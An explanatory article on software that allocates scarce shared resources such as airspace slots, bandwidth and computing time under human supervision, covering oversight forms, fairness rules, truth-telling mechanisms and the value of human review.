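# AI Allocation of Shared Resources under Human Supervision

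## What supervised allocation is and how it works

In AI allocation of shared resources under human supervision, software decides or recommends who may use a scarce resource and when, while people monitor the software and can change its decisions or rules. Air traffic managers allocate airspace this way, telecommunications operators allocate radio spectrum and network bandwidth, and data centres allocate computing time. Much of the software is decades old and uses no recent AI techniques. Newer software includes SMART, an AI-assisted traffic management system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has extended to all 22 of its en route control centres (Ryan, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, 2026).

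A resource is shared when many parties draw on the same supply, and scarce when their combined demand exceeds that supply. Unlike grain, airspace, spectrum, bandwidth and computing time cannot be stored. An opening in a stream of aircraft at 10:00 is gone at 10:01 whether or not an aircraft used it, and unused time on a radio channel or processor is lost in the same way. Demand also changes with the weather, late departures and surges of traffic, so an allocation that suits demand in the morning can waste capacity by noon, and a person or program has to keep revising it.

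Human attention also limits airspace capacity. Aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, which caps traffic, but *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) identifies the main limit as how much traffic controllers can monitor on the day. When the controller is also the supervisor (the person assigned to monitor an automated allocator and able to change what it does), time spent checking the software leaves less attention for traffic.

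### The chain from request to review

European air traffic shows the whole process. EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation, manages traffic flows across the continent's airspace. Its *ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025) covers air traffic flow and capacity management (ATFCM) from the first traffic counts to the review after the event.

Allocation starts with counts, and EUROCONTROL keeps separate ones for demand, demand after restrictions, actual traffic, and occupancy (the number of aircraft in a volume of airspace at one time). Forecasts build on these counts. Staff draft a daily plan two days ahead, settle it the day before, transfer it from a forecasting system to the live one, and keep adjusting it on the day itself.

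When forecast traffic exceeds the capacity of a volume of airspace, staff apply a regulation, which caps the rate at which flights may enter during a set period. A program called Computer Assisted Slot Allocation (CASA) then calculates a departure slot for each affected flight. CASA follows an allocation rule, which is a procedure for deciding who gets what, and when, based on requests and available capacity.

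People can set the inputs before the system computes an allocation and change individual results afterwards. In a 2025 trial of slot allocation by occupancy, EUROCONTROL required local flow managers to supply the volume of airspace, the start and end times, the rate and the reason, and let them ask for a simulation. Under EUROCONTROL's *Updates the ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025), staff may "cherry pick" flights that a local unit has nominated and force them to a required time. They must then check for side effects, such as pushing the flight into another volume of airspace that is accepting no flights. Forcing a flight to a required time is an override, which means that a supervisor replaces or rejects an allocation that the system proposed or made.

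During execution, an aircraft usually waits at the gate until its calculated take-off time, although staff can also reroute it. ENAIRE's *AIP España* (2026), Spain's official aeronautical handbook, describes a shift of emphasis away from ground delay. In the final, post-operations phase, staff review incidents and draw lessons. How much they can learn depends on the decision record, which stores what the system observed, which options it scored, which version ran and who authorised the result.

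The same steps apply to other resources, but at different speeds. A 4G base station measures, computes and executes about a thousand times a second, which is too fast for a person to intervene before each computation takes effect.

### Fixed rules, optimisers and learned models

People use "AI" for three quite different kinds of machinery in this chain, and many deployed allocators mix them.

A fixed rule ranks requests by a criterion written in advance. For departure slots, a 2010 European Union regulation gave priority to flights in the order of their planned entry into the congested location, unless the parties formally agreed on another rule that benefited the network. For example, suppose a sector can accept one aircraft every two minutes, with openings at 10:00, 10:02 and 10:04, and three flights plan to enter at 10:00, 10:01 and 10:02. In planned order, they wait 0, 1 and 2 minutes,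 for a total of 3. If the last two flights swap places, the 10:01 flight waits 3 minutes and the others don't wait, so the total is still 3. As long as no opening goes unused, the order changes who waits but not the total wait. If the 10:00 opening goes unused, each flight moves back one opening and the total rises to 9 minutes.

An optimiser searches the possible allocations for the one that minimises or maximises an objective, such as total delay, within the capacity limits. If flight *i* has planned entry time *pᵢ*, assigned time *tᵢ* and delay weight *wᵢ*, the optimiser minimises the sum of *wᵢ*(*tᵢ* − *pᵢ*), subject to *tᵢ* ≥ *pᵢ* and one flight per opening. With equal weights, the two orders above give the same sum. If a person gives the third flight a weight of 2, perhaps because many of its passengers have connections, the weighted sum is 5 for the planned order and 3 for the swapped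 one, so the second flight waits.

The two kinds occur together when a flight crosses several congested sectors. Ruiz, Kadour and Choroba (2019), researchers at EUROCONTROL, describe how a restriction in one sector can move a flight out of its first-planned, first-served position in another, so caps that local units set separately interact in ways none of them planned. They propose enhancing CASA by analysing and optimising delay across the network.

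A machine-learning model gets its parameters from data instead of from a written criterion. In air traffic, such models mostly forecast trajectories or traffic some minutes ahead, and a rule, an optimiser or a person then uses the forecasts. They can also compute the allocation itself. Railway traffic management still relies largely on operations research, the older mathematics of scheduling, but Leyli-abadi and colleagues report growing interest in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error to route trains around one another. The term "AI" is also applied to optimisation tools. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of an electricity transmission operator, and it uses optimisation to find a varied set of good options, which it presents with evidence for and against each.

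Anyone with the list of requests, including a supervisor, can check a fixed rule by hand. Checking an optimiser means running it again, because each flight's slot depends on every other flight's request. A learned forecast may have errors that show up only over hundreds of cases.

### Approval, veto and rule-setting

Supervision takes one of three forms, depending on what happens if the supervisor does nothing.

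Under approval, no allocation takes effect until a person accepts it. A data-centre scheduler might propose giving a thousand processors to one research group overnight, then wait for an operator to agree before releasing them. Under veto, an allocation takes effect unless a person stops it in time. A network controller might announce that it will move bandwidth from backups to video calls in sixty seconds, and an engineer can cancel the move. Under rule-setting, people fix the objectives and limits and review aggregate results rather than each decision. For example, the European flow manager sets a rate and a period and leaves the individual slots to CASA.

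Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain why approval and veto differ in kind. An approval requirement makes the person a gate, because the process yields no decision without them. In their account, a mandatory sign-off remains a gate however routine it becomes. A veto makes the person a switch, able to redirect a process that otherwise runs on its own. Other writers call the two positions "in the loop" and "on the loop", often loosely. If the resource can't be stored and the supervisor is distracted for ten minutes, that much capacity may go to waste under approval, while under veto the allocations made in that time go through unchecked.

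Rule-setting corresponds to what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control, combined with periodic review. It sets the conditions for future decisions but cannot correct one already under way. They count it as supervision rather than ordinary design only if people can inspect how the system behaves in use and revise the limits accordingly. A cap set at installation that nobody can revisit would not qualify.

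One supervisor may hold several of these positions. For example, the staff who set a regulation's rate can also pick an individual flight and take it out of its slot.

### Levels of automation

An older scale describes the same range of supervision in ten levels. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) applied the scale to aviation. The right-hand column below matches each level to the forms of supervision just described.

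| Level | What the computer does | The person's hold on a single allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it up or not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time to object, then acts | Veto |
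| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Correction afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Correction afterwards, for those who ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | Little or none |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | None |

Baum and Laux object that the scale makes the step from level 5 to level 6 look like any other, which hides the one place where the person's causal role changes. The scale also has no level for rule-setting, because it grades a person's control over a single decision. Someone who sets the rules may have great influence over a system that runs at level 8.

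A single level of automation also doesn't show which part of the work the computer does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore graded four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. An allocator can be highly automated in forecasting but leave most decisions to people. At NASA, Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues kept nearly the same four functions in *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, but cut the ten levels of automation to five. They still distinguished a machine that needs human approval from one that acts and informs a person who may intervene.

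The National Research Council held that the limit on a task's level of automation should depend on the task's uncertainty and risk. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller has predictable consequences, so it can be more automated. An instruction that the computer sends to a pilot is riskier because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly, so the Council wanted such tasks kept at lower levels of automation.

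### Human oversight in three layers

The levels describe a division of labour between one person and one machine, but real supervision involves more people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. This safety test only partly fits allocation, because a wasteful or lopsided division of bandwidth fails it only if waste and unfairness count as harms.

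Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers and, in an appendix, apply them to air traffic control. In the real-time layer, controllers compare the software's predicted trajectories and conflict alerts with radar, flight strips and what colleagues tell them. They can accept a recommendation, modify it, override it, ask a pilot or a colleague to verify it, switch off a function or call technical support. Shift managers watch the load across sectors and merge or split sectors to even it out. In the systemic layer, over weeks and months, experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers study logs of the software's intermediate steps, such as the wind estimate behind a prediction, replay incidents and retrain models. In the compliance layer, auditors and safety officers check all this against regulations; they can demand evidence, mandate corrections and suspend a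 system.

Approval and veto belong to the real-time layer. Rule-setting belongs mostly to the systemic layer, though a flow manager who changes a rate at midday is working close to real time.

Human supervision can be effective in three senses, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which people can take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup system for this, with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. The second is error detection, in which people notice bad outputs while the system appears to be working and decide whether to override them. The third is synergy, in which people rely on the system selectively, correcting wrong outputs and leaving right ones alone, well enough that person and machine together outperform either one alone. An organisation can manage handover and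 still fail at the other two, because controllers who cope well with an outage may still approve a plausible but mistaken sequence of arrivals.

The appendix is a template that co-authors with domain expertise filled in to try out the framework. It maps roles but doesn't measure how many errors controllers catch, so its remark that infeasible oversight is "almost unheard of" in air traffic control isn't backed by such measurements.

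### Formal authority and the ability to change an outcome

The controllers in that appendix have formal authority to override any recommendation in their sector at once. Whether they can do so usefully depends on what Gaube and colleagues call capability and feasibility. A capable person has permission to intervene, is skilled and willing, understands the situation correctly and coordinates with others. Feasibility depends on circumstances, namely how often intervention is necessary, how much effort and money it takes, how little time there is and what damage a wrong intervention might do. The researchers warn that a badly designed arrangement creates an "illusion of human control", in which people carry the responsibility but lack the means to prevent harm.

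*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter test, under which an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power over the system, epistemic access (an adequate understanding of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A veto button provides part of the causal power. If a decision is opaque, meaning that the supervisor cannot find out the reasons for it in time to use them, the supervisor can still veto it but lacks epistemic access. People may also accept recommendations without enough checking (automation bias) or lose the awareness and skill to take over (the out-of-the-loop problem).

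A veto can also fail because allocations arrive faster than the supervisor can check them. Suppose an allocator issues 120 allocations an hour, each open to veto for two minutes, and a proper check takes one minute. A supervisor who never pauses can check only 60 an hour. The other 60 take effect unexamined, even though the supervisor had the authority to veto any of them.

A supervisor can also influence allocations without changing them individually. For example, if a flow manager lowers a sector's rate from 30 flights an hour to 20, slots open every three minutes instead of every two, and the tenth flight in a full queue enters nine minutes later.

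## What theory says about allocation rules

Suppose bad weather limits a sector to one flight every five minutes. Flights A, B and C, from three different airlines, are due at 10:00, 10:01 and 10:02, and the entry slots are at 10:00, 10:05 and 10:10. Only A can use the 10:00 slot, because B and C arrive later, so the only decision is whether B or C gets the 10:05 slot. Each minute of delay costs B's airline 20 euros and C's airline 100 euros.

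| | By schedule | B and C swapped |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 min | 0 min |
| B | 4 min, 80 euros | 9 min, 180 euros |
| C | 8 min, 800 euros | 3 min, 300 euros |
| Total | 12 min, 880 euros | 12 min, 480 euros |

Both orders fill every slot, so total delay is the same and any reason to prefer one has to come from somewhere else.

### First come, first served

First come, first served gives 10:05 to B. The rule needs only the timetable, so no airline has to report what a delay costs it. But without that information, the rule can't account for which airline loses more per minute, and the delay costs 400 euros more than necessary. *Incentive-Compatible Vertiport Reservation in Advanced Air Mobility* (Su, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to using the rule for air taxis, whose operators place very different private values on the same landing pad.

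The effect of a first-come, first-served rule also depends on how it defines "first". European slot allocation orders flights by planned entry time, but a drone traffic service might order them by when their flight plans were filed. A company that schedules its deliveries days ahead would then get priority over one that flies on demand. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (2025) cites earlier work in which the imbalance of delay between drone fleets depended on when they filed their flight plans. Sachs, Evans and colleagues at Airbus and Metron Aviation warn more generally, in *Evaluating Fairness in UTM Architecture and Operations* (2020), against drone traffic rules that favour first movers and the largest operators.

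Researchers still use first-come order as a benchmark. In runway scheduling, *A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization* (2025) measures fairness partly by "position shift", the number of places an aircraft moves from its first-come position. By that measure, the swap is unfair to B by one place, regardless of the delay in minutes.

### Minimising cost

If a minute of waiting costs B's airline *b* euros and C's airline *c*, the schedule order costs 4*b* + 8*c* and the swapped order costs 9*b* + 3*c*. The swap saves 5(*c* − *b*), so a cost minimiser makes it whenever *c* is larger than *b*, however small the difference. If *b* were 20 euros and *c* were 21 instead of 100, B would wait five more minutes to save the system 5 euros.

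B's airline loses 100 euros in the original swap and gets nothing in return. Delays cost US passenger airlines an estimated 10 billion dollars in the year to September 2008, and researchers had published methods that promised large reductions. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) reports that most of these methods were not implemented, ostensibly because some airlines, like B's, would have done worse than under existing practice.

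Reducing total delay can also concentrate the remaining delay in fewer sectors. *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (2025) reports the Gini index of departure delay across sectors, which is 0 when all sectors have equal delay and approaches 1 when a single sector has nearly all of it. An extra optimisation step reduced delay without overloading any sector further, but it raised the index from about 0.58 to about 0.75. First come, first served had an index of about 0.71 in the same comparison, so it spread delay only slightly more evenly than the optimised method.

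### Max-min fairness

Under max-min fairness, the allocator raises the lowest utility (the benefit a party gets) as far as it can, then the second lowest, and so on. At the end, no party can gain except at the expense of one that has less.

Two planners who both want to protect the worst-off airline can reach opposite decisions about the 10:05 slot if one measures harm in minutes of delay and the other in euros. The first would keep the schedule order, because the swap raises the longest wait from 8 minutes to 9. The second would make the swap, because it cuts the largest loss from 800 euros to 300.

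Under proportional fairness, the other criterion that Bertsimas and colleagues analyse, a transfer between two parties is fair if the gainer's utility rises by a larger percentage than the loser's falls. Among several parties, the fair allocation is the one where no change would make the total of the percentage gains exceed the total of the percentage losses. When the achievable utilities form a convex set, meaning that any average of two achievable outcomes is also achievable, this allocation maximises the product of everyone's utilities.

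### The price of fairness

Bertsimas and colleagues define the price of fairness as the share of total utility that a fair allocation gives up:

price of fairness = (*S* − *F*) / *S*

*S* is the largest total utility that any allocation can reach, and *F* is the total under the fair allocation. In the three-flight example, utility is the money an airline saves by getting 10:05 rather than 10:10, which is 100 euros for B and 500 for C. Minimising cost gives 10:05 to C, for a total of 500 euros. If fairness means keeping the schedule order, B gets 10:05, the total is 100 euros, and the price of fairness is 80%.

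Tossing a coin for the slot lowers the price of fairness to 40%. On average, B's airline saves 50 euros and C's saves 250, for a total of 300. Proportional fairness selects this lottery. So does max-min fairness in the version that Bertsimas and colleagues use, which first rescales each party's utility to a fraction of the most it could get. Neither rule gives C a better chance of getting the slot, even though each minute costs C's airline more.

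For *n* parties with equal maximum utilities and a convex set of outcomes, the main theorem caps the price of fairness at 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n* for proportional fairness and 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² for max-min fairness. These caps are 8.6% and 11.1% for two parties, 30.6% and 44.4% for five, and 81% and 96% for a hundred. B and C have unequal maximum savings, so a companion formula applies. It caps the price of max-min fairness at about 47%, slightly above the coin toss's 40%.

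Max-min fairness can cause its largest possible loss for five parties, as a share of the total, in an ordinary network. Three links in a row can each carry one unit of traffic. Three short connections each use a different link, and two long connections each use all three. Giving each short connection a full unit yields a total of 3 but leaves nothing for the long ones. Max-min fairness gives all five connections a third of a unit, for a total of 5/3, which is 44% less.

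Unlike bandwidth, a slot can't be divided, so slots satisfy the convexity condition only if the allocator may assign them by lottery. Even then, the airline that loses the lottery bears the whole delay. Without convexity, the price of fairness can approach 100% even for two parties. Bertsimas and colleagues show this with a resource that is worth 1 to whoever gets all of it and almost nothing to either party if they split it.

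### Why an airline overstates its cost

A cost minimiser depends on the costs airlines report, because only each airline knows its own connections and crew hours. Suppose a minute of delay really costs C's airline 10 euros. If it reports 10, B goes first and C's eight-minute delay costs 80 euros. If it reports 100, C goes first and its three-minute delay costs 30. The false report saves C's airline 50 euros but costs B's airline 100, so the true total rises from 160 euros to 210. A supervisor who reviews only the reported costs sees an improvement, because the optimiser's log shows the swap reducing the total from 880 euros to 480.

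B's airline can respond by reporting 101, and C's by reporting 200, and so on until the figures are uninformative. Sachs and colleagues expect drone operators to behave similarly, staying within the rules but using them creatively, even if this makes the system less efficient.

### Payments that make honesty pay

A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism removes the incentive by charging each party the cost its presence imposes on the others. With the original figures of 20 and 100 euros, B would enter at 10:05 if C were absent, and its delay would cost 80 euros. With C present, B enters at 10:10 and its delay costs 180 euros, so C's airline pays the difference of 100 euros. B's airline pays nothing, because C enters at 10:05 whether or not B flies. A's airline also pays nothing.

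If C's true cost is only 10 euros a minute, overstating it now wins C a slot worth 50 euros for a charge of 100. If the true cost is 100 euros a minute, the slot is worth 500 and the charge is still 100, and reporting 1,000 would change neither figure. C's report affects whether it gets the earlier slot but not the price, which depends on B's report.

Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, prove that telling the truth is each party's best strategy under the general Vickrey mechanism, whatever the others report. Party *n* pays αₙ, the most reported value the others could have got without *n*, minus the reported value they get from the chosen allocation. Its net benefit is its own true value plus the others' reported value, minus αₙ. Since *n* cannot change αₙ, it does best when the allocation maximises its true value plus the others' reported value, and the mechanism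 chooses that allocation when *n* tells the truth. A second theorem shows that, under weak assumptions, this is the only payment rule that makes truth-telling the best strategy whatever others do, always yields the efficient allocation and charges losing bidders nothing.

The 100 euros go to the authority, however, and B's airline is still worse off than under the schedule. Giving it the money would reward it for overstating its costs, because it could then report 90 euros a minute and collect 450. If B's airline owned the 10:05 slot, the authority would have to charge C's airline 100 euros and pay B's airline 500 to give both a reason to report honestly, and cover the other 400 itself. William Vickrey pointed out this need for a subsidy in his 1961 paper. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, adds that the tax or overhead that raises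 the money also reduces efficiency, which the theory leaves out.

Several of Rothkopf's other reasons apply to slots. Honest bids reveal a bidder's private costs, which suppliers and unions can use in their next negotiation. A bidder may also lack the cash to bid its true value. Rothkopf once advised a bidder who valued a spectrum licence at 85 million dollars but could finance only 65 million. When the same parties bid against each other every day, today's best bid depends on tomorrow's competition, so bidding truthfully may not be the best strategy over the whole series. In 2007 Rothkopf knew of no general VCG process in commercial use, though Facebook has since sold advertising through one.

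Some bidders can also collude. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, one company will pay 2 billion dollars for two spectrum licences together but nothing for either alone. Two rivals each value a single licence at half a billion dollars, so they should lose. If each bids 2 billion for one licence, they win both and pay nothing, because removing either one would not change the total value the remaining bidders could get. One company bidding under two names can do the same. This weakness arises when a bidder needs items in combination, as is normal in airspace, where a slot in one sector is useless without a slot in the next.

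The authority also has to solve the allocation once with everyone present and once more for each paying party, with that party left out. The proof of truthfulness holds only if every solution is optimal. According to *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, essentially all reasonable approximations for auctions where parties bid on combinations of items remove the guarantee of truthfulness.

Chakrabarti and Dixit (2026), in *Paying for Space*, tested how well incentives for honesty hold up when the allocation is only approximate. They simulated three aircraft sharing a landing corridor in 70 randomly drawn situations, with one operator exaggerating its costs a hundredfold. Without payments, the operator gained on average by lying. With VCG-style payments, it did better on average by being honest, but in some runs it still gained by lying, so the researchers call the method "incentive-aware"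 rather than strategyproof (meaning no one can gain by lying). Central planning took 147 seconds for three aircraft and 924 for five. The landings in the three-aircraft test took 18 to 22 seconds, so this version could not replan during an approach.

Bargaining is another way to get the swap. Any payment between 100 and 500 euros from C's airline to B's leaves both better off. Im, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight*, automate a related trade among managers of airspace sectors. The managers take turns picking an option. The chooser gives up tokens with each pick, and everyone who accepts that option receives tokens. They stop when they all pick the same option or hardly care which they get. A regulator adds a tax-like charge and steers later proposals towards lower system cost. Each manager can keep secret how much it values a token, but the regulator must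 be able to see or compute the operating costs behind the proposals. The scheme also assumes that everyone follows the protocol.

### Dominant resource fairness

A computing job needs both processors and memory, so dividing one of them fairly does not ensure that the overall allocation is fair. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends max-min fairness to jobs that need several resources. A user's dominant resource is the one they take the largest fraction of, and the rule equalises those fractions across users.

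In the standard example of dominant resource fairness, two users share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, or 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is user 1's dominant resource. Each of user 2's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, or 3/9 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so processors are user 2's dominant resource. The scheduler repeatedly starts a task for whichever user has the smaller share of their dominant resource.

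| Task started for | User 1's dominant share | User 2's dominant share | Processors left | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 2/9 | 0 | 8 | 14 GB |
| User 2 | 2/9 | 3/9 | 5 | 13 GB |
| User 1 | 4/9 | 3/9 | 4 | 9 GB |
| User 2 | 4/9 | 6/9 | 1 | 8 GB |
| User 1 | 6/9 | 6/9 | 0 | 4 GB |

User 1 ends with three tasks and user 2 with two. Each holds two thirds of its dominant resource, more than the half it would have if they split the cluster equally.

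Users do game schedulers. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, so some users ran empty loops to raise their measured usage. Under dominant resource fairness, users gain nothing by lying about their needs, and nobody is charged. If user 2 claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, the scheduler still starts two of that user's tasks. In a market that gives each user half of everything and lets them trade, the same lie raises user 2's share of the processors from 55% to 60%. But the market uses all the memory, while dominant resource fairness leaves 4 GB idle.

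*Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) reports that dominant resource fairness is widely used in cluster computing. In *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, Parkes, Procaccia and Shah point out that the rule's guarantees assume users need resources in fixed proportions, and they analyse the case of indivisible tasks separately. A job that can run with less memory by using more processor time does not meet the fixed-proportions assumption. The rule also ignores urgency, so a hospital's overnight analysis and a student's experiment count the same unless someone assigns them different weights.

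### Learned policies

A learned policy is a machine-learning model that computes the allocation itself. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters to raise its reward, a score its designers define. The policy's trade-offs therefore come from the reward and from the traffic it trained on.

If the reward is minus the total delay, both orders of B and C earn −12, and which airline gets 10:05 may depend on chance details of training. If the reward is minus the cost in euros, training favours the swap. But if most of the expensive flights in the training traffic belonged to one large airline, the policy could learn to favour that airline even on days when its delays cost little. A model trained to imitate past dispatchers would also learn their priorities, including unwritten ones.

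A supervisor can read B's weight in a cost minimiser, change it and run the program again, but a learned policy has such a weight only if its designers made it an input. The supervisor can still test a learned policy by holding the traffic fixed, raising C's reported cost step by step and noting when the order changes. A correct cost minimiser changes the order at 20 euros. A policy that changes it at 60 gives each euro of C's cost a third of the weight it gives each euro of B's, whatever its designers intended. VCG payments would not easily solve the problem of false reports here, because their guarantee requires the best possible allocation both with and without C, and a learned policy may find neither.

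### What people have to decide

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) open *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* by asking how to design the "right" objective, and admit that the notion of what is right "can be fairly nebulous". In their 2011 paper, they list five conditions that a fair division between two parties might satisfy, such as wasting nothing and treating the parties alike, and report that under mild assumptions no scheme meets all five. A similar conflict arises in computing clusters, where no rule can waste nothing, guarantee each user at least an equal share of some resource, and also ensure that extra machines never reduce anyone's allocation. These results rule out some combinations of properties, but someone still has to choose which property to give up.

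For the three flights, people have to decide whether to count minutes or euros, because max-min fairness gives opposite answers for the two. They also have to decide whose losses to compare. If B and C belonged to one airline, it would welcome the swap and keep the 400 euros. Sachs and colleagues define equity as the same treatment for stakeholders with similar characteristics. But B and C are scheduled a minute apart and their costs differ by a factor of five, and no calculation shows which of those facts should determine whether they count as similar.

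Weights raise the same problem. In the auction that Su and colleagues propose, the service provider sets a weight for each operator, perhaps to help newcomers, and another to balance congestion against the operators' valuations. The optimiser works with any weights it receives. It also cannot determine whether being due at 10:01 gives B's airline a right to the 10:05 slot, and with it a claim to compensation. Nor can it determine whether a loss today should earn priority tomorrow, a form of compensation that Chakrabarti and Dixit suggest. If nobody has settled these questions beforehand, a controller who approves or vetoes the swap settles them for B and C alone, and may settle them differently for the next pair.

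## When theory predicts that a human supervisor helps

Suppose people have agreed on what an allocator should minimise, so that each allocation is right or wrong by that standard. A supervisor who reviews individual allocations then helps by replacing wrong ones and does harm by replacing right ones. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, compared people with machines using the probability of each kind of mistake and the harm it would do. The same method gives the value of a review.

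### The gain from one review

Let *p* be the chance that an allocation is wrong, *d* the chance that the supervisor corrects a wrong one, and *L* the loss that a correction avoids. Corrections then avoid an average loss of *pdL* per decision. If the supervisor overrides a right allocation with probability *f*, and each such override does harm *C*, these overrides do an average harm of (1 − *p*)*fC* per decision. Each review also adds a loss *r* in time and delay.

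gain per decision = *pdL* − (1 − *p*)*fC* − *r*

Suppose a supervisor corrects 60% of wrong allocations (*d* = 0.6) and overrides 5% of right ones (*f* = 0.05), with *L* = 10, *C* = 2 and *r* = 0.

| | 2% of allocations wrong | 1% of allocations wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by corrections | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| Lost to mistaken overrides | 0.098 | 0.099 |
| Gain per decision | +0.022 | −0.039 |

The supervisor is equally skilled in both columns. Halving the system's error rate halves the losses that corrections can prevent, but the supervisor still spoils correct allocations as often as before. The gain is zero when *p* = (*fC* + *r*)/(*dL* + *fC*), which is 1.6% here. If each review costs 0.05, the break-even error rate rises to 2.5%. These values are illustrative, but experiments have measured detection rates, and researchers can get a rough idea of how often overrides help from override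 logs.

The calculation also assumes that the supervisor keeps overriding as readily as before. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) applies signal detection theory to people working with automated classifiers. The theory separates sensitivity (how well someone tells wrong from right) from the response criterion (how much evidence they need before acting). A supervisor with fixed sensitivity can lower *f* only by also lowering *d*. In the theory's standard model, our supervisor does best at a 1% error rate with a much more cautious criterion, overriding about 0.6% of right allocations and correcting about 27% of wrong ones. The gain is then +0.015 instead of −0.039.

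So the supervisor did harm because they did not become more reluctant to overrule the system as it improved. To adjust, they would have to know that the error rate had fallen, and even then a review cost above 0.015 would cancel the gain. How their manager scores them also matters. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that counting only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, and therefore recommends also counting the correct items they change.

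### Rare, very large losses

An average can hide the rare, large losses that supervision is supposed to prevent. Suppose one wrong allocation in 100 causes a loss of 1,000 and each of the others causes a loss of 10. The average loss is then 19.9, and at a 1% error rate the original supervisor's gain rises from −0.039 to +0.020. Anyone who estimated *L* from ordinary errors would reject a useful supervisor. This mistake is easy to make because the large loss occurs on average once in 10,000 decisions, so a log of 1,000 decisions has a 90% chance of containing none.

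The result depends on the supervisor catching the large errors, though. If they correct fewer than about 40% of those, the gain is negative again, and an error nobody has seen before may be harder to recognise than a routine one. Mistaken overrides can also, in rare cases, do very large harm, for example if a flight forced to a new time overloads another sector. If one mistaken override in 500 causes a harm of 1,000, the average harm *C* doubles to about 4 and the gain falls to −0.078.

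Some organisations may not want to rely on averages. They can instead require a minimum chance of catching a specified error whenever it occurs. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) calls this minimum a floor, and models an organisation whose staff check work with an automated checker that sometimes fails. Requiring that staff be able to catch at least half the errors without the checker did not raise the organisation's lowest achievable cost when the checker was mediocre, but raised it by about 15% when the checker was very good. An organisation can set a floor without estimating how often a rare failure happens, but the floor justifies a supervisor with a negative average gain only if that supervisor can meet it.

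### How many decisions one person can check

In the earlier example of 120 allocations an hour, suppose a review takes 40 seconds instead of a minute, so one person can check 90 an hour. The other 30 take effect unchecked under veto, but under approval they join a queue that holds 120 allocations after four hours, many for slots that have already passed.

Naito (2026) states in *Flow-by-Flow* that, in general, the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Here 120 reviews need 4,800 seconds and the hour has 3,600, so the supervisor can cover only 75% of them. Cutting each review to 30 seconds would let the supervisor cover them all. But at a 2% error rate, this increases the total gain only if *d* stays above 0.57, even assuming that hurrying causes no extra mistaken overrides.

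A more accurate AI does not necessarily reduce the supervisor's burden. If the AI makes 120 allocations an hour with a 2% error rate, 2.4 of them are wrong. A supervisor who reviews 90 at random and corrects 60% of the errors among them leaves about 1.3 errors an hour. If the error rate halves and the operator responds by automating twice as many allocations, there are still 2.4 errors an hour. But the supervisor, still reviewing 90, now covers only 37.5% of the allocations, and about 1.9 errors remain.

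Hiring more reviewers may only delay overload. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays it by 2.6 years. Naito is discussing patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work. Airlines can't add flights that quickly, but software can generate requests for bandwidth or computing time almost without limit.

### Choosing which decisions to check

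The simplest approach for a supervisor who can't check everything is to review a random sample, which gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate and can include errors that no automatic warning would flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this advantage for a US food-assistance programme. Even when AI flagged every error of the types it could detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought only 21 jurisdictions to their accuracy target, while adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number to 27. However, a random sample is likely to miss rare errors. A supervisor who samples 30 allocations an hour for eight hours has about a 2.4% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 10,000 decisions.

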